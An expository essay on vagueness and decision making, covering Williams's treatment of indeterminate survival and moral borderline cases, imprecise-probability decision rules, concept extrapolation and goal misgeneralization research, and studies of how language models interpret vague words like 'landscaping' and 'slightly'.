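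The verdicts also depend on what the bird values. Williams points out that, in classical logic, the number of blue things is the same as the number of things of which it is true that they are blue. Gap theorists, who reject the principle linking truth to the facts, have to distinguish these two numbers. If the bird simply values blue things, a gap theorist should say it is indeterminate whether pecking left gives N or N + 2. An epistemicist would also get N if the bird wanted only clearly blue things. So people's choices alone don't show which theory of vagueness they hold.

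Gap theorists can use the distinction to settle some moral cases. If the rule is never to make it true that you have broken a promise, you may vote for Fred, because it is not true that you promised Mary anything. A glut theorist with the same rule would have to vote for Mary. But rewording the rules will not settle every case, because "permissible" itself has borderline cases.

Williams tests the theories on those cases too. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue and can bring it either a blue spoon or a fork whose colour is between green and blue. You should obviously bring the spoon. A gap theorist who permits every act that is not truly forbidden must permit the fork as well. If she instead permits only what is truly permissible, then when you have to choose between the fork and a red knife, she permits neither, although the fork is clearly better. Glut theorists face the same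 two problems.

A degree theorist can tell you to choose whatever is permissible to the highest degree, which ranks the spoon above the fork and the fork above the knife. Williams thinks this is the most promising non-classical answer, but he notes that the corresponding rule for uncertainty, to choose the act most likely to be permissible, is bad advice.

In a well-known example, which Williams discusses elsewhere, a flood is coming and ten miners are all in one of two shafts, but you don't know which. If you block the shaft they are in, everyone lives, and if you block the other, everyone dies. If you do nothing, one miner dies. You should do nothing, even though blocking one of the shafts would certainly have a better outcome. A degree theorist's rule needs to depend on how bad each mistake would be, as well as how far each act is permissible.

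### Investing for someone who may be you

Williams's other main example uses the Cabinet, an imaginary machine invented by Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, and the machine disrupts his body and mind so much that it is indeterminate whether he is Omega, the person who comes out. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, and if he rejects the offer, he will spend the money on a last party.

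Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100, and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for riches and 10 for the party:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the machine either leaves Alpha unharmed or destroys him, with even odds. The expected value is then 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. By the same calculation, he should invest whenever his credence that he will survive is above 10 per cent.

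In the original Cabinet, Alpha may know exactly what the machine will do to every particle in his body. It is still indeterminate whether he will survive, and this gives him no probability of survival to use in a decision table. The lack of a fact is no more reason to use 50 per cent than 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent he should reject the offer.

Alpha might treat the share of sharpenings on which he survives as a probability and invest whenever the reward to Omega is large enough. Williams thinks that only epistemicists and degree theorists can justify this. He also argues against refusing every offer, however large, because that treats indeterminate survival exactly like death, and against accepting every offer, because that treats it exactly like survival. He is left with the view that Alpha may accept or refuse the offer, and might choose differently if someone wiped his memory and made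 the same offer again.

This argument assumes that survival is what matters to Alpha, which Derek Parfit denied. If Alpha instead cares about how strongly Omega's memories and plans are connected to his own, he can care about Omega to some extent, and the size of the reward will then matter in the ordinary way.

### Caprice and Randomize

Williams considers two rules for choosing without odds. Under Caprice, an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. Investing is best on the sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega, and rejecting is best on the others, so Alpha may do either. Under Randomize, Alpha must choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If Alpha is Omega on half of them, he should be as likely to invest as to reject.

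Alpha must know which sharpenings are admissible to follow Caprice, and must also know their weights to follow Randomize. Both are hard to know in unforeseen cases like the Cabinet, a machine that nobody who shaped the expression "same person" had in mind. As with the radiating metal, the weights depend on how one divides up the sharpenings.

Neither rule allows a compromise that is second best on every sharpening. Williams illustrates this with a patient who is borderline between life and death. The doctor can give expensive treatment, cheap but less effective treatment, or no treatment, and any money she saves will help other patients. Here is the case with some made-up values:

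| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Cheap treatment | 8 | 8 |
| No treatment | 0 | 10 |

If the doctor does not know whether the patient is alive and thinks the odds are even, the cheap treatment is best, with an expected value of 8 against 5 for each of the others. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, no sharpening makes the cheap treatment best, so on Williams's view it is definitely wrong, and the doctor must choose between the expensive treatment and none. An epistemicist can choose the cheap treatment, just as someone who did not know where the miners were could sensibly do nothing.

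### Choices that bind later choices

Alpha could lose money by applying either rule to each choice separately. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels the payment to Omega. The refund would pay for a modest party worth 5. If he is Omega, accepting would leave him with +5 instead of +100, so he should refuse. If he is not, accepting would leave him with −95 instead of −100, so he should accept. Caprice permits both responses. But if he invests and then accepts, he ends up with +5 or −95, which is worse on every sharpening than the +10 or −90 he would have had by rejecting the original offer. If he chooses at random with even chances both times, this will happen a quarter of the time.

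Williams therefore makes earlier choices limit later ones. Once Alpha has acted, he must set aside every sharpening on which that act was not the best. After he invests, the only sharpenings left are those on which he is Omega, so he must refuse the money.

The same procedure also models a forced march through the nine unclassified shades. If a speaker is asked only about shade 9 and chooses a sharpening at random, she has a 1 in 10 chance of calling it bluege, because it is bluege on only one of the ten sharpenings. If she has already called shades 1 to 8 bluege, only two sharpenings remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 2. This captures the pressure to keep giving the same answer. But Williams concedes that it does not easily explain Raffman's observation that people who have switched then take back their last few answers.

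Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose Alpha can also accept a few dollars, worth 1, and choose between investing and rejecting five minutes later. He loses nothing by waiting, so he should obviously take the money. But he knows that he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 from investing now. If he is not Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, less than the −90 from rejecting now. Waiting is not best on any sharpening, so both rules forbid it.

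Alpha could solve the problem by planning now what he will do in five minutes. On every sharpening, the best plan begins with waiting. But a complete plan would have to cover every choice he might ever face, and Williams doubts that ordinary people can make such plans.

He calls his more ambitious answer mind-making. When Alpha has to choose, he makes up his mind about whether he is Omega. He knows this judgement is arbitrary, but it becomes a real belief that he must act on from then on. It is also indeterminate which choice is rational. On the sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega, a rational person would invest after waiting. So if Alpha assumes he will act rationally, waiting is worth 101 on those sharpenings and, by the same reasoning, −89 on the others. Waiting is then best on all of them. The drawback is that, on each sharpening, he is certain what he will do in five minutes, although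 he knows the chance of his doing it is only one half.

Mind-making has another odd consequence. Suppose that, instead of waiting, Alpha can let a coin decide and receive the same bonus. The values are again 56 and −94, so he must not toss the coin, even though tossing it offers the same outcomes with the same chances as waiting and then choosing at random. Williams finds this bias towards deciding in person "both intriguing and puzzling". He defends it by saying that someone who tosses a coin, unlike someone who decides, has not committed himself, so he may still accept the broker's later offer and lose money. That is a good reason not to toss the coin if another offer is likely, but it is hard to see why Alpha should give up the bonus if he knows that no offer will follow.

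Williams holds that when Alpha chooses an act by making up his mind, it is indeterminate whether the act is right. But, as with the credences about the hidden patch, no neutral observer could fault him. Williams compares this to decriminalising something without making it legal.

By this standard, you could bring the bird the fork even when you have the spoon, since doing so is not definitely wrong. Williams answers that a person who wants to do right reliably will make arbitrary judgements only as a last resort. That gives the correct advice, which is to bring the spoon, but it relies on a view about what conscientious people are like, because the rule about permissible acts does not exclude the fork.

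### When a small bonus changes nothing

Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, discusses Ruth Chang's test for telling hard choices from ties, which is that a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but doesn't make a hard choice any easier. If you don't mind whether you donate to a charity by Visa or Mastercard, and Visa adds half a per cent to your donation, you should use Visa. But if you can either repay money you owe or use it to help your home village in an emergency, adding half a per cent to the help you could give the village doesn't settle what to do.

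Indeterminacy can explain why a small bonus may not settle which of two options is better. Adapting Williams's figures, suppose a box of goods would do 20 units of good at either an arts charity or a charity for homeless people. The two kinds of good are hard to compare, and any weight for the arts from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, with the rest going to homelessness. If the arts weight is 0.4, the arts gift is worth 8 and the homelessness gift 12. If it is 0.6, the arts gift is worth 12 and the homelessness gift 8. A bonus that adds 1 to the arts gift's value raises it to 9 in the first case and 13 in the second. The homelessness gift is still better in the first case and the arts gift in the second, so it remains indeterminate which is better.

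An epistemicist who thinks all these weights are equally likely gets a different result. Each gift has an expected value of 10 before the bonus, and the bonus raises the arts gift to 11. She should now choose the arts charity, and so would think the two gifts were tied before the bonus. She can avoid this result by saying that she has a range of credences about the correct weight instead of exact ones. But then she can no longer use the simple method of expected value, which was the main practical attraction of treating vagueness as ignorance.

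The Cabinet also passes Chang's test. With a bonus of 1, investing is still the better choice if Alpha is Omega and still the worse one if he is not. Only a bonus of more than 10 would make it better in both cases. For an epistemicist, the two options would tie only if Alpha's credence that he would survive were exactly 10 per cent, and a bonus of any size would then break the tie.

John Broome argued that hard choices between values are cases of vagueness, and Williams agrees. Chang disagrees because she thinks a hard choice leaves a further question about what one should have done, while a decision about whether Herbert is bald does not. Williams replies that nothing important depends on whether Herbert is bald, and he imagines a case where something does. Alpha will receive some benefits and must choose whether Omega or Beta will do forced labour in return. Beta is someone else, but it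 is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta and for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, he should choose Omega, who will then have earned his own benefits. If he is not, he should choose Beta, who will suffer less. Tossing a coin seems callous, and Alpha could reasonably go on worrying about his choice.

Williams traces the worry to how people reach such judgements. Alpha thinks he judged correctly, but he knows he could just as easily have made the opposite judgement. An unreliable procedure can lead to the right act, just as an unreliable coffee machine can make a good cup of coffee. Alpha has no reason to be confident in the procedure, so he will be tempted to reopen the question.

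Even if Williams is right, vagueness differs from conflict between values. Dougherty observes in *Vague Value* (2013) that there may be no precise point in an embryo's development at which destroying it becomes wrong, but this does not seem to be a conflict between two values. He adds that incomparability can itself be vague. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are not comparable in creativity, and imagine a series of less and less creative Michelangelos. Eventually one of them is clearly less creative than Mozart, but there seems to be no first one who is comparable with Mozart. Passing Chang's test is therefore not enough to show that a hard choice is a borderline case.

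### Ignorance of facts or of morality

An epistemicist who applies the standard method to moral cases still has to decide whether the ignorance involved is factual or moral. Suppose the outcome of one act is worth 1 if it involves keeping a promise and 0 if it does not, and whether it does is borderline. A second act has an expected value of 0.8. If the ignorance is factual and your credence that the first act involves keeping a promise is 0.5, its expected value is 0.5 and you should choose the second. But Williams thinks people's ignorance of morality makes no difference to what they ought to do. On this view, if you are ignorant of the correct moral rule, the first act is worth either 1 or 0, depending on that rule, and you cannot tell which act you ought to choose.

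Williams leans towards calling it factual ignorance, because you know the rule that people must keep their promises and are unsure only whether it applies. He admits there is a case for the other view. You know everything that happened at the party, so perhaps your ignorance is about which of two precise rules about promises is correct. The question is easier when the vagueness is in what someone promised. If a plumber has promised to install a pipe safely and the work is borderline safe, the plumber seems to be ignorant of a fact about the pipe.

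The factual answer is less convincing when the vague word is "permissible". Dougherty says that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and that thirteen strangers might be a borderline case. You know how many people will die either way, so the truth you don't know seems to be a moral one.

Sepielli (2010), in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*, proposes using expected value for moral ignorance too. He thinks choosing the act most likely to be right is not enough, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that saving your friend instead of the thirteen strangers is permissible. If it is permissible, saving her is 10 units better than saving them, and if it is not, saving her is 100 units worse. The expected difference is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so by this method you should save the strangers.

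An epistemicist has reason to doubt that a mistake near the boundary could be so serious. If it is permissible to save your friend instead of twelve strangers but not instead of thirteen, saving your friend instead of thirteen may be only slightly wrong. But the loss from choosing wrongly may instead jump at the boundary, and then the boundary's exact position matters a great deal. Hawthorne discusses related questions about continuity in ethics.

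### Reasoning as if there were a boundary

Mosdell (2015), in *When to think like an epistemicist*, defends epistemicism on practical grounds. He argues that people who use classical logic to manage seemingly vague situations need practical principles to connect the logic with what they want it to represent. In his view, good practical reasoning, rather than metaphysical necessity, supports the formal commitments of epistemicism. Someone could then reason as if "alive" had a sharp boundary without claiming to have discovered one.

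Classical logic alone would not tell the doctor which treatment to give. She can infer that her patient is either alive or not, but Williams accepts that inference and still forbids the cheap treatment. To justify giving the cheap treatment, she would also have to assign probabilities to the two possibilities.

There is a practical argument for letting her do so. Suppose 100 doctors each have one such patient, all in exactly the same condition. If the doctors decide independently, and half give the expensive treatment and half give none, the total value is 500 on every sharpening. If they all give the cheap treatment, it is 800 on every sharpening. Williams permits each doctor's choice when they split this way, but together they do definitely worse than if they had all compromised. His rule that earlier choices bind later ones prevents such losses for a single person but not for people who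 decide separately.

Williams could reply that the doctors should choose a policy together. Giving all the patients the expensive treatment yields a total of 1,000 if they are alive and 0 if they are dead, and giving none reverses these figures. The cheap treatment would still not be best on any sharpening, so he would have to forbid it as a policy too. People who would prefer a guaranteed 800 have grounds to reason as epistemicists do here, whether or not they believe in hidden boundaries.

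People who rely on the odds could still misjudge whether to keep investigating. Another scan may help a doctor who is unsure about the patient's brain activity, but not one who already knows it in full. Gamester (2025) argues in *Expressivism and moral vagueness* that resistance to inquiry can explain what moral vagueness is. On his proposal, expressivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts, can separate borderline moral cases from clear ones by whether inquiry could settle them.

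The following table compares the views for someone who already knows all the ordinary facts about a borderline case:

| View | Attitude | Permissible acts | Can further inquiry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Uncertainty about a hidden fact | Those with the highest expected value | A little, since evidence about how people use the word may change the odds |
| Gap theory | No confidence in either answer | Those not truly forbidden | No |
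| Glut theory | Full confidence in both answers | Those truly permissible, even if also truly forbidden | No |
| Degree theory | Confidence that matches the degree of truth | Those permissible to the highest degree | Only if the degree is unknown |
| Mind-making (Williams) | An arbitrary but binding judgement, once a choice is unavoidable | Those best on some sharpening that earlier choices leave open | No |
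| Vagueness as indecision (MacFarlane) | Indecision about where to draw the line | Those that fit a workable plan for using the word | Not to find the line, but it may show which plan would work best |

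## Acting only on what every admissible reading supports

Under Caprice and mind-making, you may act on any admissible reading that your earlier choices leave open. A more cautious agent could adopt the supervaluationist's standard for truth and do only what every admissible reading of its instructions supports. But "supports" can mean several things, and similar-sounding versions of this rule lead to different choices.

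### Three rules and one table

Statisticians and philosophers developed most of these rules for people who cannot settle on exact odds and so work with a whole set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a set as a credal committee, whose members each have exact opinions and may disagree about what to do. The admissible readings of an instruction can take the members' place. Three possible rules are:

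1. Exclude an act only if some other single act is better on every reading.
2. Do an act only if it is acceptable on every reading.
3. Choose the act whose worst result on any reading is the best.

Decision theorists call the first rule maximality and the third maximin. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) defines both. It also defines E-admissibility, which, like Caprice, keeps every act that is best on at least one reading.

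Suppose the owners of a park tell a machine to keep vehicles out, and "vehicle" has four admissible readings. The machine needs a policy for doubtful arrivals. It can tow them away (A), make riders get off and push (B), or put up a sign to warn pedestrians (C). On the fourth reading, toys are not vehicles, so towing away a child's pedal car is a serious mistake. Later, visitors start arriving on powered artificial legs, which nobody had considered, and someone points out a fifth reading, on which a machine that its user wears is not a vehicle. The scores are invented:

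| | A: tow | B: get off and push | C: sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Reading 4 | −5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average of four | 6.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst of four | −5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reading 5 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of five | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Worst of five | −5 | 0 | 3 |

On the first four readings, B is better than C, so maximality excludes C and keeps A and B. Someone who treats the readings as equally likely will choose A, which has the highest average. Maximin selects B. The result of the second rule depends on what "acceptable" means. If any score of at least 0 is acceptable, B and C pass and A fails, so this rule allows C, which maximality excludes. If only the best act on a reading is acceptable, no act passes, because A is best on three readings and B on the other.

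The fifth reading brings C back, because C is no longer worse than B on every reading. C also now has the best worst case, so maximin switches from B to C. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) states that, under maximality, fewer acts survive when the set of probability functions is smaller. Adding a reading can therefore bring an act back but never exclude one. Under the second rule, adding a reading can only exclude acts, because each reading is another test that an act can fail.

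So the advice depends on which readings the designers admit, which is the point in dispute in an unforeseen case. A designer who never thinks of the fifth reading will choose B under maximin, and nothing in the calculation will show that a reading is missing.

Maximality also allows compromises that Caprice rules out. Caprice forbade the cheap treatment for the patient between life and death, but maximality allows it because neither alternative scores higher than it on both readings. Maximin requires it, because its worst score is 8 and each alternative's is 0.

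### Rinard's third verdict

Maximin can be too cautious when choices come one after another. Suppose someone offers you two bets on shade 5. The first costs you 10 if the shade is bluege and pays 15 if it is not. The second pays 15 if it is bluege and costs 10 if it is not. Each bet alone could lose you 10, so under maximin you would refuse both, even though accepting both would gain you 5 on every reading. Adam Elga devised these bets for a statement with unknown odds, and argued that no rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later acknowledged that a certain kind of rule does.

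Susanna Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, applies supervaluationism to the set of probability functions. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every one. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. For Elga's bets, it is indeterminate whether you may refuse either bet on its own, but refusing both is determinately impermissible.

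In the park, with four readings, it is indeterminate whether the machine may choose A or B, and C is determinately impermissible. With five readings, all three are indeterminate. An obvious objection is that this gives the machine no guidance, since the disagreement among the readings was already known. Rinard replies that her critics wrongly assume that an acceptable theory must classify every act as either permissible or impermissible. That is a good defence of the theory as a description of what is settled, but the machine still has to do something at the gate. A supervaluationist could add that it may do anything that is not determinately impermissible, or that it should then use maximin. But the guidance would then come from the added rule, and the verdict of indeterminacy does not determine which rule to add.

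Jon Williamson (not the epistemicist Timothy Williamson) argues that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis because they leave many options impossible to compare. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that representing such options was one of the reasons for using sets. This answers him if the aim is to describe someone's beliefs accurately, but it helps less if the aim is to design a machine that has to act.

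Rinard's theory also conflicts with a common kind of caution that Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. When the prize is the same, most people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". Maximin explains both choices, because the chance of red is a third while the chance of blue could be zero, and the chance of "not red" is two thirds while the chance of "not blue" could be as low as a third. But no single probability for blue makes both choices best, because if red is more likely than blue, then "not blue" is more likely than "not red". The same conflict arises if the 60 balls are all painted shade 5 and the bets are about whether the ball is bluege.

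Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, reports Seamus Bradley's objection that Rinard's theory makes this cautious pair of choices determinately impermissible. Karge proposes counting each probability function as a vote and following the majority. If your probabilities for the statement in Elga's bets range from 0.1 to 0.8, about 71 per cent of the votes favour accepting the first bet and 57 per cent favour accepting the second, so you should take both. In Ellsberg's case the votes tie, and the cautious choices become indeterminately permissible.

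Voting works less well for readings of an instruction. Three of the park's four readings support A, so under a majority vote the machine should tow away the pedal car, which is not a cautious action. The result also depends on how we count readings. If we split the fourth reading into four, one for each of four kinds of toy, B wins by four votes to three.

### When no act passes, and whom to ask

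Sometimes no act is acceptable on every reading, even by a modest standard. Suppose a clinic tells a machine to send a child's test results to the mother and to nobody else. One woman provided the egg and another gave birth. If the machine sends the results to only one of them, it breaks the instruction on the reading that makes the other the mother. If it sends them to both or to neither, it breaks the instruction on both readings. Waiting is also risky, since the child may need treatment soon. The machine could choose the act whose worst case is least bad, or ask someone at the clinic.

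Whether asking helps depends on what the person already has in mind. Stuart Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. If the clinic's manager always meant the woman who gave birth, one question will settle the matter. If she never imagined that the two roles could belong to different women, her answer will be a new decision, and the machine should not treat it as evidence of what she meant before.

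The manager's decision may still be useful, because she has authority over the instruction and can replace it, for instance by saying what the results are for. But someone whose concept is unsettled is easily influenced. Armstrong notes that people's judgements about new moral situations can depend on how they heard about the case and which analogy they thought of first. A manager who would agree to "Shall I send them to the woman who gave birth?" might equally have agreed to "Shall I send them to the genetic mother?" The machine could reduce this risk by describing both options, but her answer still wouldn't reveal a settled view, because she doesn't have one.

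### Several heirs to one concept

Armstrong's distinction comes from his work on model splintering, which he began publishing in 2020. Franklin and colleagues say that human concepts refer to collections of correlated features, and that a model splinters when those features stop occurring together and the old label no longer fits well. Concept extrapolation extends a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a value, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation. They exempt only concepts that can be formalised mathematically, though the history of "polyhedron" suggests that even those can splinter before anyone has formalised them.

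Armstrong also formally defined splintering for rewards, the scores that a machine learns to maximise. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, and the machine earns a point for each red object it counts. When it later meets red eggs, it could keep counting red objects or count cubes instead, and both policies fit everything that happened in training. On Armstrong's definition, a reward splinters when it has no simple continuation in a richer model of the world, or has several simple ones that disagree. These continuations are much like admissible sharpenings, because they have to match the clear cases and the simplicity requirement excludes absurd ones. But Armstrong does not settle what "simple" means, just as supervaluationists have trouble saying what makes a sharpening admissible.

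In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. "Temperature" has at least two, the quantity that physicists define and how hot something feels. He thinks concepts in physics usually have only one, though he allows that physicists may have discarded others. Newton's "mass" is an exception if Hartry Field is right that relativistic mass and proper mass have equal claims to be its successor.

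Armstrong proposes having a program produce several candidate extensions of a concept from the same training data. In one test, every training picture of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every picture of an unsmiling face has the word "sad". When the program is then given smiling faces marked "sad", it should produce one candidate that classifies them by the face and another that classifies them by the word.

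The right number of candidates is less obvious. Armstrong describes pictures of either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures by any single curve. He found that new, unlabelled pictures show which features matter. If they include a zero above a one, the program should separate top from bottom. If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, it should separate left from right. This is a sensible way to limit the candidates, but the program cannot complete the list before it receives the new cases.

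Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were equally good accounts of the goal. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
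|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Follows the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent sometimes jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. The other two trained agents used an algorithm that explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced both candidate goals. For the last agent, a person chose between two pictures, each showing success under one of these goals.

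Armstrong and colleagues call the agent that averages "prudent", but averaging is not always cautious, since in the park case it leads to towing. It worked in the experiment because an agent can usually go right and also get the coin. The experiment also had only two candidate goals, and the people running it knew which was correct. It shows that a program can recover, in one game, a goal its designers already had, but it doesn't test a concept that people haven't settled.

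For harder cases, Armstrong suggests that a machine could become more cautious as more continuations of its reward disagree, or avoid situations in which they disagree. In the interview, he concedes that one can easily construct examples where concept extrapolation fails because there are too many options and the consequences of a wrong choice are too bad. He lists several ways to choose among extensions, such as using human feedback, idealising that feedback, or taking the most likely extension at each step, and says that nobody knows which would work best.

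### Classifiers that agree until the pictures change

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) had meanwhile developed a similar method for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train one network with several "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Training rewards the heads for labelling the training pictures correctly and for making their answers on new, unlabelled pictures as statistically independent as possible. They then find the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, obtain labels for those, and keep the most accurate head. A few labels help a lot, but only if the labellers have settled answers about those pictures.

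*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a different worst-case rule, based on regret, which is how far an act falls short of the best act available. In the park, the largest regret on any reading is 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. Minimising the largest regret selects B both before and after the fifth reading is added, so this rule is steadier than maximin in the example. In the experiments, a second program chose training levels on which the agent's regret was high, which usually gave the agent more levels that separated the true goal from a substitute. In one game, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when only 1 per cent of the available levels separated the two. The method still needs some of these levels, with the correct reward attached, so it cannot help with a case wholly absent from training.

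More recent work treats disagreement between classifiers either as a warning or as a fault. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear aerial or satellite pictures and disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can signal an unfamiliar picture. These heads may show that something is unusual without offering sensible alternative classifications of it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead reduce disagreement among equally accurate models, for example by correcting labels that no good model can predict, and combine the results in a single model. That makes sense when the question has a right answer that the models are missing, but in a borderline or unforeseen case it could hide the best evidence that people have not settled the question.

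In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) measured how often networks that make no errors on familiar pictures depart from the intended rule on edited ones. Each picture contained three handwritten digits. The network had to judge the left of the other two digits if the first was below 5, and the right otherwise, answering "yes" if the chosen digit was 5 or more. In the training pictures, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a rule about colour gave the same answers as the rule about shape. Networks trained on 60,000 pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks departed from the shape rule in 26 per cent of cases, because they had learned the colour rule. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the figure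 fell to 3 per cent.

The researchers also devised a way to find out which rule a network follows. They start with every candidate rule that fits the observed pictures, make an edit for which the candidates predict different responses, and discard those that predict the network's response wrongly. They repeat this until no permitted edit can separate the remaining rules by more than a small tolerance. If the true rule was among the original candidates, every remaining rule is correct, within that tolerance, about every permitted edit. The procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per picture, and its result was correct in all 1,728 runs in which the true rule was a candidate.

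The guarantee fails without warning when the true rule is not among the candidates. The researchers built three networks whose inner workings matched none of the candidates. In one set of tests that included edits to those workings, 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false guarantee, because the candidates all agreed and were all wrong. Twenty randomly chosen edits exposed 69 per cent of these errors.

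A machine that acts only when all its readings agree has the same weakness, and random checks could help here too. The park's designers could show the owners randomly chosen cases on which every listed reading gives the same verdict. If the owners object to a verdict, a reading is missing. But unlike a network, which gives a definite response to each edit, a person with an unsettled concept may have no definite answer to give. If she answers anyway, each answer would rule out readings that nothing had counted against before, and she could end up choosing a single reading without realising it.

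## How AI systems treat vague instructions

People who instruct a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely next words, seldom list the admissible readings of their instructions. They write "keep it polite" or "increase the budget slightly", and the model has to produce something definite. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how models respond to such words. Most of their tests concern borderline cases rather than unforeseen ones, because test writers can include only cases they have thought of.

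### Is a trampoline landscaping?

In the US case Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co., the parties disputed whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work covered installing an in-ground trampoline. US judges often settle such disputes by asking how ordinary speakers would understand the word. One judge in the case, Kevin Newsom, put the question to ChatGPT. He reasoned that language models learn from so much everyday text that they can predict how people ordinarily use words.

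*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, a policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages a navigation device in the car. In an earlier study, 1,346 people had judged whether the policies covered the losses, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide", with about 30 answers per story. The researchers gave the same stories to 15 models and worded the question in nine ways. For example, they put "no" before "yes", asked whether the loss was *not* covered, or asked whether the model disagreed that it was covered. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

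With the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 stories, and three of those six gave the same answer to all 138. The model's verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story.

That last figure makes the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4, look worse than it was. It gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the stories. Some wordings also contain several negatives, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, and Purushothama and colleagues note that people find these hard too. A model's mistake over "disagree" is a misreading of the question and has no bearing on whether "accessory" has borderline cases.

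GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation between stories in how many people thought the loss was covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, these probabilities predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of stories, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered". Some of the errors were large. In one story, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

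The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond predicting text, because Newsom's argument depended on the amount of text models learn from. They report that the newer GPT-5, tested in a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, was fairly stable under rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still did not match people's judgements well. All the stories concern insurance, and the models had no equivalent of "can't decide".

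Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model can predict what people say. Williamson holds that majority opinion does not fix a word's boundary, so a correct prediction that 60 per cent of people would call the device an accessory would not settle whether it is one. The prediction may be enough for a court that wants to know only how ordinary people would read a policy.

### Turning "slightly" into a number

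Someone who asks a system to increase spending "slightly" leaves it to choose the amount. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) measured the amounts chosen by one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to divide an imaginary team's time among three tasks by entering exact percentages. The instruction was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with one of nine other words in place of "slightly". Tabach ran each instruction 30 times at each of two randomness settings. Further runs that stated the current share of time brought the total to 6,620.

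With deliberate randomness turned off, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led the model to allocate 50 per cent of the architects' time to innovation in every run. "Moderately" typically led to 45 per cent, less than "slightly" did, and the five strongest words to between 60 and 70 per cent. But the instructions did not include how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so the model may have treated the four weak words alike because it had no starting figure to increase.

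The runs that stated the current share are better evidence. When it was 0 or 5 per cent, the strong words produced a share about 40 percentage points higher than the weak ones. At 50 per cent the gap was 5 points, and at 75 per cent all ten words typically led to the same new share, 80 per cent. Some narrowing makes sense because a share of 75 per cent cannot rise by 40 points, but it could still rise to 76 or 95 per cent, and people who write "slightly" and "drastically" presumably want increases of different sizes. At 89 per cent, the model made no change in 121 of the 300 runs. It always made a change when the word was weak, but never did with several of the stronger words.

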